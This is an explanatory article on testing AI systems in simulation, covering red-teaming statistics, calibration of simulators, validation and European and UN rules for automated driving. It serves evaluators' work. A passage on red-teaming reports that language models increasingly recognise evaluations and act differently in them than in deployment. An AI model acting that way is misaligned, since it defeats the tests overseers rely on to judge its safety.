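# Testing AI systems with simulators, surrogate models and digital twins

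## What is simulated, and the argument for relying on it

Before an AI system goes into use, its developer, and increasingly a regulator, wants to know how it will fail. They can test the system with real people, roads or patients, or run it in a computer simulation of those surroundings. Engineers tested aircraft and cars in simulation long before chatbots existed, but developers now simulate a wider range of things, including users, attackers, software tools and streets. Whether a good result in simulation can replace a real-world test depends on what the developer simulated and what question the test has to answer.

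The system under test is the AI system whose behaviour the testers want to evaluate. The term distinguishes it from the other AI models that modern tests often include to act as the user, the attacker or the judge.

### Testing the real system

In direct adversarial testing, usually called red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the actual system fail, in the setting where people will use it or one close to it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the key advantage over a fixed set of test questions is that a red team can adapt to the system and design inputs that bring out its worst behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no settled view of the scope or structure of an exercise, and that developers apply the term to anything from a full security assessment to a check of a few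 features.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. This makes it hard to know what to conclude when a red team finds nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get.

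Direct tests are also slow. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated tool with more than 45 attack strategies that cuts a comprehensive assessment from weeks to days, though no fixed set of attacks can be complete. Such automation helps with software but does little for a car or an insulin pump, where a trial lasts as long as the drive or the night. Some trials are too dangerous to run at all, such as testing an emergency brake by sending a child into the road. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, list danger, cost and time among the reasons for replacing real measurements with simulated ones.

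Rarity is the hardest obstacle, because the failure rate that testing can rule out falls only in proportion to the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives a bound of about 3/n.

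Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from keyhole operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. By this rule, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. At one trial a minute, day and night, that takes nearly six years, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying AI agents, traces the general point to work by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993.

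*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass that test 59% of the time. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and they are better at detecting more frequent harms. If a harm occurs once in a hundred prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it.

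All of this assumes independent trials, an assumption that real tests tend to violate unintentionally. Test writers often rephrase a few templates. If prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each family, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Asking each question only once causes a different problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeatedly gave a small open model the same prompts and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its answers most repeatable. Estimates from only a few samples were substantially too low.

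Simulation is appealing because a fast simulator on enough machines can run three million trials in a tolerable time without injuring anyone.

### Simulators, digital twins and population models

A simulator is a program that imitates the environment or people the system will meet and responds to what the system does. For example, if the simulated car brakes late, the simulated pedestrian is in a different place. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a simulated test result and the result the same test would give in reality. Liu and David attribute much of this gap to idealised assumptions about details such as friction, changing light or sensor delay. They also note that simulated data often lacks rare events. This is a problem because rare events are a large part of the reason for simulating.

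"Digital twin" is harder to define. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it strictly as a virtual counterpart of a particular system that mimics its structure and behaviour, takes in new data from it over time, makes predictions and informs decisions about it. Information has to flow both ways between the system and its counterpart. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, use this flow to distinguish twins from similar models. With a digital model, someone moves the data by hand. With a digital shadow, data passes automatically from the physical thing to its virtual copy. With a full twin, the copy also acts back on the physical thing. One of their examples is a jet engine in service, whose sensors keep updating a model that estimates the engine's remaining working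 life.

Many people use the term "digital twin" for any model fitted to one individual, even if nobody updates it, and several experts told the National Academies' committee that there is no commonly agreed definition. Updating matters for testing because engines wear and patients age, so a model that matched its subject in March may no longer match it by November.

A population model is a generic model whose parameters vary across individuals according to a distribution that researchers have estimated from population data. Each set of parameters drawn from this distribution describes a plausible but fictional person. Researchers can draw many sets to create a virtual population, like the virtual patients of the diabetes simulator on which they test insulin-dosing algorithms. Good performance across this population is stronger evidence about patients in general than about any particular patient,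 whose parameters may be rare in the distribution or fall outside it.

### Three things a surrogate can replace

A surrogate model is a simpler or more available model that testers use in place of something else, often without saying what. There are at least three possibilities.

The simulated part of a test can be a person. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of a red team's instructions changes what the team finds. In its controlled experiments, one language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote the attacks on five others, where a real exercise might use human attackers.

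The system being simulated can itself be a slow simulator. Zech and David describe a digital twin of a port structure in which a detailed physics simulation was too slow for real-time use. Its builders ran the simulation under many loads, trained a neural network on the results and used the network for live predictions. Such slow simulations are common. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) mentions an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit, and a thorough test requires hundreds of such runs.

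The simulated part can also be the system under test itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which an attacker develops on the target, from transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on another model and then tries on the target.

A modelling error has different effects in each role. A poor imitation of an attacker tries the wrong attacks, but the answers still come from the right system. A poor copy of a simulator gets the physics wrong. A poor copy of the system under test yields results about a different system, which may be irrelevant to the one people will use. One experiment can contain more than one substitution. The red-teaming study used open-weight targets, one partly compressed to save memory, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* cautions that compression may weaken a model's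 guardrails relative to full-precision or closed frontier models. Treating the study's success rates as facts about a closed commercial model adds a second substitution, this time of the target.

### Recordings, and surroundings that react

In an open-loop test, the system receives a recording. For example, a driving model gets camera footage of a human's trip and proposes a path, and a program scores the path. The footage continues unchanged whatever the model proposes. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car moves as the model proposes, its view changes, and the other traffic may respond. Some tests combine the two approaches. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely and sees newly generated views, but every other car follows its recorded path and will not brake for it.

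Open-loop tests use real data and take few resources to run, but their results can disagree badly with those of closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains why. Recordings contain only situations that a competent driver got into, while a system driving for itself must also handle situations caused by its own earlier mistakes. Open-loop scoring may also penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one. Closed-loop tests have a weakness too, because their results depend on how the simulator models the car and the traffic.

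*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) shows how much open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree. It compared driving models before and after further training by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). One model, Qwen-Drive, gained between 0.016 and 0.083 points in open loop but lost between 0.318 and 0.442 in closed loop on the same scenes. Another, ReCogDrive, also gained in open loop and lost in closed loop. Its first planned path in closed loop matched the open-loop one to within 4 centimetres, so its losses built up afterwards, as the car's own decisions affected the situations it faced next. A third model, NoRD, kept its gain in both. Open-loop scores are therefore some evidence, but a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether a gain will hold in closed loop.

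The same division applies to conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays recorded chats with a new model, but a recorded chat does not contain what the user would have typed after a different answer.

### How often, and whether at all

"Is it safe?" can mean either how often the system fails in ordinary use or whether a determined adversary can make it fail. The 3/n rule applies to the first question, but people often use it to answer the second.

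A chatbot that has passed the 520 prompts could still fail on 0.57% of attempts. At that rate, an ordinary user with one awkward request will probably never see a failure, but an attacker who makes 400 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports tests in which an adversary with repeated attempts got through about half of the protections.

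Attack success rates mostly do not answer the adversary question. As Chouldechova and colleagues argue, such a rate estimates a probability that depends on which requests the attacker makes, under what constraints, and on what counts as success. Counting the best of fifty tries instead of a single try raises the rate even though the system stays the same. Frequency estimates likewise depend on where the cases come from. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once so far to bound the chance that the next session will show a type nobody has yet seen. Its experiment drew all the sessions at random from one fixed population of 4,961, but an attacker does not pick sessions at random.

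A single reproduced failure shows that the failure can happen. A clean record never proves that it can't, though some clean records are much stronger evidence than others. In an example with invented rates, Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that campaign fails to break a model, the result is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of around one in a thousand. To know that a campaign is this good, its organisers have to try it on a model they know to be unsafe, and almost no laboratory reports having done so.

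### The argument for replacement

Suppose a developer has run three million simulated trials without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the system fails less than once in a million trials in the simulator. Kaur explains why this bound does not automatically apply to real use. A test with no failures on cases from one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because the system may fail on cases that are very rare in the test but common in real use. The simulated result can replace the direct test only if five premises hold.

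1. The simulator reproduces the conditions that matter.
2. What holds for the generic model holds for the case at hand, whether that is a patient, a city or a group of users.
3. The failures that matter can occur in the simulator, and the testers can find them there.
4. The system under test behaves in the simulator as it would outside.
5. The testers can bound the remaining error with the real data they have.

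These can fail separately. A driving simulator may match every measured braking distance and still contain no mattress lying on a motorway. It may also be accurate for one city and inaccurate for the next. Medicine has long experience with this second kind of mistake, because researchers often judge a drug by a convenient measurement instead of by illness or death. Kaur notes that doing so is legitimate only if the measurement predicts the real outcome in the population that will take the drug.

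The premise that a system will behave the same way in simulation as in deployment has no counterpart in older engineering. Unlike a bridge in a wind tunnel, a language model might recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them than in deployment.

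Bounding the remaining error may be the most important step in the argument. Developers turn to simulation because real observations are scarce. If checking the simulator to one part in a million took three million real trials, using it would not reduce the need for real trials. The case for replacement therefore depends on being able to validate the simulator with far fewer real observations than the direct test would have needed.

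Using simulation to supplement direct tests requires weaker assumptions. Suppose a team uses the simulator only to propose failures, then tries each one on the real system. A false alarm wastes an afternoon. The simulator needs to resemble reality just well enough for a useful share of its failures to carry over, and the system needs to behave similarly in both only some of the time. The team doesn't have to bound the remaining error, because it checks each proposed failure on the real system. Failures that the simulator misses leave the team no worse off, provided it also keeps testing elsewhere. This condition is easy to break. Nejati and colleagues describe a common way of saving time in which a surrogate discards unpromising test cases and only the rest are run on the original system. A failure that the surrogate cannot reproduce then never gets a real test, so the team is again relying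 on nearly the full premise that failures can occur and be found in simulation.

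## Calibration and the error it cannot remove

Most simulators have parameters that nobody can measure directly. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) gives the example of spot welding, where an electric current melts two sheets of metal together. An engineer can set the current and the load on the electrodes, but cannot measure the electrical resistance where the sheets touch, which the simulation also needs. In a driving simulator, tyre grip or brake strength can be similarly hard to measure. Calibration means adjusting such parameters until the simulator's output agrees with observed data. A calibrated simulator can match that data closely and still make badly wrong predictions for conditions the data do not cover.

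### Finding the parameters

Suppose a developer wants to test a driving system in simulation and needs the simulated car to stop in the same distance as the real one. The simulator computes stopping distance with the textbook formula v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The developer has measured some stopping distances on a test track but does not know a.

The developer chooses *a* as the parameter to adjust and gives it a plausible range, perhaps 3 to 10 m/s². They run the simulator at each speed driven on the track with a trial value of *a*, subtract the simulated distances from the measured ones, square the differences and add them up. Then they try other values until the total stops falling, a method called least-squares fitting. If each simulator run takes hours, they can search with a fast surrogate instead. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional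 Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes this common practice.

Least squares gives one best value, although neighbouring values may fit almost as well. Bayesian calibration gives a range of plausible values. It starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what the developer believed about the parameter *a* before seeing the measurements, and gives more weight to values that make the measurements more probable. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, shows how plausible each value is given the data. *Bayesian Calibration and Model Assessment of Cell Migration Dynamics with Surrogate* (2025) argues that searching directly for a single optimum is inconsistent with what experimenters know. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, had made a similar complaint about the practice of their day, which was to fit the parameters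 ad hoc and then predict with the fitted values. In a safety test, the developer can use the range to run the driving system with the weakest plausible brakes as well as the most likely ones.

The kind of parameter the developer adjusts also matters. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish physical parameters, which have a scientific meaning, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. An odd value is acceptable for a tuning parameter, but a wrong value for a physical parameter such as deceleration is a bigger problem, because the developer will treat it as a fact about the car and use it at speeds nobody drove on the track.

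### Four sources of uncertainty

The range for a covers only uncertainty about the parameter. A simulated stopping distance can also be wrong because of errors in its inputs, the conditions of the particular run. If the true distance is 0.5v + v²/16, as in the example below, an error of 1 km/h in the recorded speed corresponds to about 1.2 metres of stopping distance at 110 km/h. Better instruments reduce this error.

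Some simulators also contain deliberate randomness. A traffic simulator may draw other drivers' reactions at random, so two runs with identical settings end differently. The developer can average this out over more runs, which takes more computer time. Randomness in the real system complicates calibration further. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, points out that the mismatch between simulator and reality is then partly random, so analysts can no longer treat it as a fixed curve.

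The remaining source of error is the form of the model, whose equations are wrong or leave something out. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists wrong or incomplete science and programming bugs among the causes of this error. Neither extra runs nor a more precise estimate of a will reduce it. It can also change what the parameters mean. Rougier (2009), in *Notes on statistical modelling for complex systems*, observes that abstraction in modelling makes the precise meaning of a parameter ambiguous. In a simulator with no reaction delay, for example, "deceleration" becomes whatever number best makes up for the missing delay.

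Engineers still try to separate these sources because each needs a different remedy. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) calibrates in three steps, separating what engineers don't know about the parameters from variability that would remain even if they knew more. It represents errors in the model's form by making the parameters random, which lets engineers use a simplified, less computationally demanding bridge model without overstating its accuracy.

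### The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the error of form its own term in the equation:

observation(x) = ρ × simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the known conditions, such as the car's speed, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as its deceleration. The scale factor ρ corrects a simulator whose results are too large or too small by the same proportion everywhere. The noise ε is measurement error, which varies between measurements and averages out over repeated experiments. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference that remains at condition x even with the best parameter values, and repeating the experiment at the same x does not average it out.

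Many later versions drop ρ. Tuo and Wu note that it can count as one more parameter to calibrate. ρ would add nothing useful to the braking simulator, since doubling both ρ and a leaves every stopping distance unchanged.

The discrepancy δ is an unknown curve, so the analyst needs a prior over curves. This is usually a Gaussian process, under which nearby conditions tend to have similar discrepancies. The prior is typically centred on zero, so before seeing data the analyst expects the simulator to be right on average but allows its error to vary with conditions. The analyst then estimates θ and δ together from the measurements and adds the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output when predicting. Kennedy and O'Hagan applied the method to data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia.

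### A missing half-second

Suppose the car's true stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/16 metres, with v in metres per second. The first term is the distance the car covers in the half second before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking at 8 m/s². The simulator leaves out the delay. The developer measures stops at 30 and 50 km/h, where the true distances are 8.5 and 19.0 metres, and fits the parameter a by least squares.

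With c = 1/(2a), the simulator's formula becomes cv². The best-fitting c is the sum of v² times the measured distance, divided by the sum of v⁴, which gives 0.101. The inferred deceleration is about 4.9 m/s², just over 60% of the true value. The calibrated simulator predicts 7.0 metres at 30 km/h and 19.5 metres at 50 km/h. If track measurements typically scatter by a metre, the developer has no strong reason to reject the simulator after one stop at each speed. At 110 km/h it predicts 94.5 metres, but the car needs 73.6.

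The weak brakes compensate for the missing delay fairly well at town speeds. But the distance lost to a delay grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the compensation becomes less accurate as the car goes faster. A driving system that brakes in time on a real motorway could crash repeatedly in this simulator, and running the test three million times would not remove the error.

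The developer cannot find the right value of a by adding a discrepancy term. With a at 8, a discrepancy of 0.5v makes the simulator match reality at every speed. With a at 4.9, a discrepancy of roughly 0.5v − 0.039v² does the same, and every other deceleration has its own matching curve. Tuo and Wu make the general point that nobody could determine θ and δ uniquely even with perfect knowledge of both the physical system and the simulator, which statisticians describe by saying that θ and δ are confounded.

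The estimate then depends on the analyst's prior, and an ordinary prior can make it wrong. Collins and colleagues mention a common prior that favours smooth, small discrepancies. Between 30 and 50 km/h, the discrepancy is 4 to 7 metres with the correct deceleration but never more than about 1.5 metres with the wrong one. This prior therefore pulls the estimate towards the wrong deceleration.

### The simple machine

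Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this confusion in an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Their simulator computes work as βx. The machine itself loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so the true β, the machine's efficiency at low effort, is 0.65.

O'Hagan reports the results of fitting β with no discrepancy term. Eleven observations at efforts between 0.1 and 2 gave an estimate of 0.549 with a standard deviation of 0.063, so the true value was still plausible. With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the estimate was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which put the true value more than six standard deviations away. With 91 observations between 2 and 6, it was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Unlimited data over those last two ranges would give 0.565 and 0.529, with no uncertainty. The estimate therefore depends on the range of efforts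 measured, although the value of a physical constant should not.

His other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and cools as the medium cools. When the simulator was fitted to 91 early readings, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, but the real peak was 12.2. When it was fitted to a longer period that included the peak, it predicted 11.9, but its estimate of the initial heating rate moved further from the true rate of 10, from 10.6 to 12.8. Someone judging the simulator by its predictions would have thought its parameters were improving.

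Adding a discrepancy term helped with part of the problem. In the simple machine, the range for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, outside that range because all the data were below 4, more observations made no difference. Far from the data, a discrepancy term centred on zero returns to zero, so the prediction comes from the calibrated simulator alone.

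In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) likewise describe the method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for predicting the physical response. Collins and colleagues report that statisticians still widely consider it a gold standard for interpolation, meaning prediction between conditions already observed.

### Whether more data cures it

More track time would help a developer detect the error, but it would not correct the prediction. Suppose measurements at each speed scatter with a standard deviation of one metre. A single stop at 30 km/h and another at 50 would typically give a 95% range for the deceleration *a* of about 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². With a hundred stops at each speed, the range shrinks to between 4.89 and 4.99, and the prediction for 110 km/h becomes 94.5 metres, give or take one, which is far more precise but just as wrong.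 However, the average real stop at 30 km/h is now 1.5 metres longer than the simulated one, with a standard error of only 0.1 metres, so a developer who checks the fit will see that the model is missing something.

Finding out what the simulator is missing is harder. The developer might guess that it omits a fixed distance, perhaps because the track crew starts measuring too early. Adding 2.6 metres to every stop, with braking at 5.9 m/s², matches the real distances at 30 and 50 km/h exactly, but so does the correct explanation, a half-second delay with braking at 8 m/s².

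| Speed | True distance, with delay | No delay, braking at 4.9 m/s² | Fixed extra 2.6 m, braking at 5.9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | 7.0 m | 8.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 13.3 m | 12.5 m | 13.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | 19.5 m | 19.0 m |
| 110 km/h | 73.6 m | 94.5 m | 82.0 m |

At 40 km/h, the stopping distances under the two explanations differ by 17 centimetres. The developer would need about 200 stops at each of the three lower speeds to make that gap twice its standard error. At 110 km/h the gap is more than 8 metres, so a few stops there distinguish the explanations better than hundreds at the lower speeds, provided the developer has measured the low-speed distances well.

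Refitting a simulator to data from the new conditions can still produce wrong predictions if the developer keeps the old equations. When the simulator has no delay term, fitting it to stops at 30, 50 and 110 km/h raises the deceleration a to about 6.3 m/s². Its prediction at 110 km/h is then within a metre of the truth, but at 50 km/h the simulated car stops in 15.4 metres and the real one needs 19.0. This error is more dangerous than the original one, because a driving system that starts braking 17 metres from a child at that speed would pass the simulated test and hit the child on the road. The new data help only if the developer also changes the form of the model, by adding a delay or a discrepancy term.

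For motorway braking, a few extra test stops are easy to add. They let the simulator predict between observed speeds instead of far outside the data, and it can then cover many combinations of conditions that nobody has driven. But the developer may be unable to get real data for the rare or dangerous cases that led them to use a simulator.

### Knowledge about the discrepancy

Justified knowledge about the discrepancy can sometimes replace that data. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter of their machine only after giving the discrepancy a realistic prior. O'Hagan's conditions are that friction causes no loss at zero effort, that the loss curve is flat there, and that the loss grows as effort rises. An engineer could defend these modest conditions without having seen the data.

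Something similar is possible in the braking example. A stationary car has a stopping distance of zero, so the car can't be adding a fixed distance to every stop. A delay is consistent with this, because it adds distance in proportion to speed. If the developer has good reason to believe that the simulator is missing a constant delay, and adds one, more data makes its predictions more accurate. With one stop each at 30 and 50 km/h, the predicted distance at 110 km/h has a standard error of 14 metres, which makes it nearly useless. A hundred stops at each speed reduce the standard error to 1.4 metres, with the prediction centred on the true distance.

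Analysts can also express vaguer knowledge. If physicists trust a model more at small x than at large x, for example, they can use a Gaussian process whose spread grows with x, as Nuclear TALENT's course notes *The KOH and BOH frameworks* describe. When there are few observations, someone has to supply such judgements, and the *Discussion* in the documentation for the software package mogp-emulator recommends asking experts about the discrepancy directly. An expert can be wrong, and data from inside the fitted range may never expose the mistake. Collins and colleagues warn that, under the standard method, the prior on the discrepancy can keep affecting the parameter estimates however much data analysts collect.

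Newer methods rely on assumptions too. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) adds many kinds of artificial discrepancy to simulator output and trains a neural network to infer parameters from the result. The network should then handle real discrepancies that resemble the artificial ones. Li and Xiong split the discrepancy into a part that would remain at the true parameter values and a part caused by using the wrong ones. Their method accurately predicted how the mirrors of chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data, so reliable extrapolation is possible.

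However, their method can tell the two parts apart only if the analyst supplies an average for the remaining discrepancy over some chosen set of conditions. They suggest using zero when the analyst has no better estimate. In the braking example, assuming an average of zero between 30 and 50 km/h would give a deceleration of about 4.7 m/s², slightly worse than the ordinary least squares estimate. The correct average, 5.6 metres, would give 8 m/s², but the developer could calculate that average only by already knowing about the half-second delay.

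Mechanics gives developers some basis for predicting how a braking model will go wrong. It is much harder to predict how a simulated customer will differ from a real one, or whether the difference will grow when the customer is angry. Developers who simulate people therefore rely more on observations from the conditions they care about.

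## Validation for a stated use

Calibration makes a simulator agree with data the developer already has. The developer then validates the simulator by checking, on data not used in the calibration, whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. People often confuse validation with verification, which means checking that the program does what its designers specified.

The specification of the braking simulator is the formula v²/(2a). If the developer enters 50 km/h and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a correct program returns 12.1 metres. A program that returns 156 metres has a bug, probably a missing conversion from kilometres per hour to metres per second, and verification will catch it. The program that returns 12.1 metres passes verification, but the real car takes 19.0 metres to stop because of the half-second delay, which the specification omits. The developer can find this omission only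 by comparing the simulator with the real car.

Suppose the developer checks the calibrated simulator against new stops at 40 km/h and finds that it predicts a stopping distance 0.8 metres too short. Whether that error is acceptable depends on what the developer is using the simulator for. The error does no harm if they are testing whether the car stops short of pedestrians in town, and count a simulated stop as a pass only when it leaves two metres to spare. But if they want to know how the car responds to a queue on the motorway, they can learn almost nothing from the stops at 40 km/h about the simulator's much larger error at motorway speed.

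A simulator can be judged adequate only for a context of use, which is the specific question and decision for which someone will rely on its output. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms, but not for human trials.

### Why nobody can prove a model true

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case against general claims of validity in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about models of groundwater and similar systems, which governments were using for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. By "verification" they meant showing that a model is true, which is a stronger sense than engineers use, and they argued that this is impossible for a model of any natural system.

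Modellers can't prove that a model of an aquifer is true in the way mathematicians prove a theorem, from axioms that state everything it depends on. An aquifer is an open system, whose behaviour depends on things they have not measured and in some cases cannot, such as the permeability of the rock between the wells. They fill the gaps with assumptions, so if a prediction fails, they don't know whether the model or an assumption was wrong. If it succeeds, they still can't conclude that the model is true, because a false model may imply the same observation and two errors may cancel out, as the weak brakes and the missing delay nearly do at town speeds. Several different models also usually fit the same data. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that agreement with observations only partially confirms a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

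The logic is sound, but it is less relevant to the choice between simulated and real tests than it seems, because it applies to any general claim about the world. A thousand timely stops on a real track don't prove that a car is safe either. A regulator needs to know how strongly each kind of test supports the claim at issue.

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argued that agreement with data may confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but not the model itself. A model known to be false can still be adequate for a purpose. For example, the miscalibrated braking simulator overestimates every stopping distance at speeds above about 46 km/h. It is useless for estimating how often the car would crash on a motorway, but it could show that a car has enough room to stop, since a real car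 would stop in a shorter distance.

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker added that a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how well the model matches its target. For example, a very accurate model that takes a week to run is inadequate for a team that needs a thousand results within a few days.

Parker's standard also makes validation harder, as she acknowledged. Agreement with data is evidence of adequacy only if success on those data is relevant to the purpose. A developer who wants to rely on the braking simulator to err on the safe side at 110 km/h needs a reason to think it will. The stops at 40 km/h are evidence against this, because the simulated distance there is too short. The worry about prediction that Oreskes and her co-authors raised therefore remains, but it now concerns a specific claim that the developer can argue for and test.

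### The European rules for simulated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) turns this idea into law for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. A manufacturer may offer simulation as evidence, but approval may not rest on simulation alone, and the approval authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out how the manufacturer establishes the credibility of its toolchain, the linked set of simulation programs. The assessment covers five properties:

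- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and what risks come with it;
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data;
- correctness, meaning the soundness of its data and algorithms;
- usability, meaning the training and experience that its users need;
- fitness for purpose, given the vehicle and the conditions it will drive in.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its shuttle avoids pedestrians. It first describes the test objective, the toolchain and the modelling assumptions, and explains how those assumptions limit what the simulation can show. It then lists the scenarios on which it will validate the toolchain and the limits of their parameters, perhaps speeds up to 50 km/h on dry roads. It must also set a tolerance, the amount by which simulated and real results may differ, and justify it for the test objective. The validation must then show that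 the toolchain meets this tolerance. Setting the tolerance first makes it harder to choose one to suit the results.

The record-keeping rules require the manufacturer to document the data it used for validation, show that they cover the functions it wants to simulate, and describe how it calibrated the parameters. It must also keep every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification and be able to trace each output to the setup that produced it. If a model contains randomness, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, so an inspector who doubts a result can ask for the run to be repeated.

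Verification under the regulation includes looking for bugs, estimating numerical errors such as rounding, and varying the inputs to find which ones affect the results most. For validation, the manufacturer compares simulation with reality on measures such as how often a sensor detects an object, the vehicle's speed over time, or when braking begins. It may do this for separate parts, such as the camera model and the brake model, or for the whole system. Validating only the parts is risky because their errors can add up even if each is within tolerance, for example if the camera model detects pedestrians slightly too early and the brake model stops the car in slightly too short a distance.

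The manufacturer then estimates the uncertainties in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and uses the toolchain to calculate how much they make the results vary. Wide variation calls for a safety margin. If stopping distances are uncertain by 1.5 metres, a simulated shuttle that stops one metre from a pedestrian should not count as having passed. The whole assessment produces an "envelope", the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence.

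The regulation sets no numerical tolerance. A single number would be hard to defend, since an error that is harmless in one context of use can be fatal in another. But without one, the manufacturer has to propose the standard that the authority will judge it by. Part 4 also never expressly requires validation data to differ from calibration data, so a manufacturer could try to present a good fit to the calibration data as validation. The authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the complete toolchain, but the value of that check depends heavily on how often it runs them.

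The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change Part 4. It revised some definitions, one figure and a provision on suppliers, and added an annex on automated valet parking, which sets a top speed of 30 km/h and has its own list of test scenarios. The amendment is meant to prepare for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, starting with valet parking, after which credibility rules written for small fleets will apply to vehicles sold in unlimited numbers.

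### The UN regulation of June 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also demonstrate the driving system's design and its compliance with traffic law through simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

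The rules exist as a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and as a Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the second system, including the United States, are expected to start bringing some or all of the text into national law. The UN Regulation will not take effect before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the UN (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object, although UN News had expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. If more than a fifth of the contracting parties object, the UN Regulation will not take effect.

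The manufacturer combines the three kinds of test in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Regulators audit the manufacturer's scenarios to see whether they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-fail tests.

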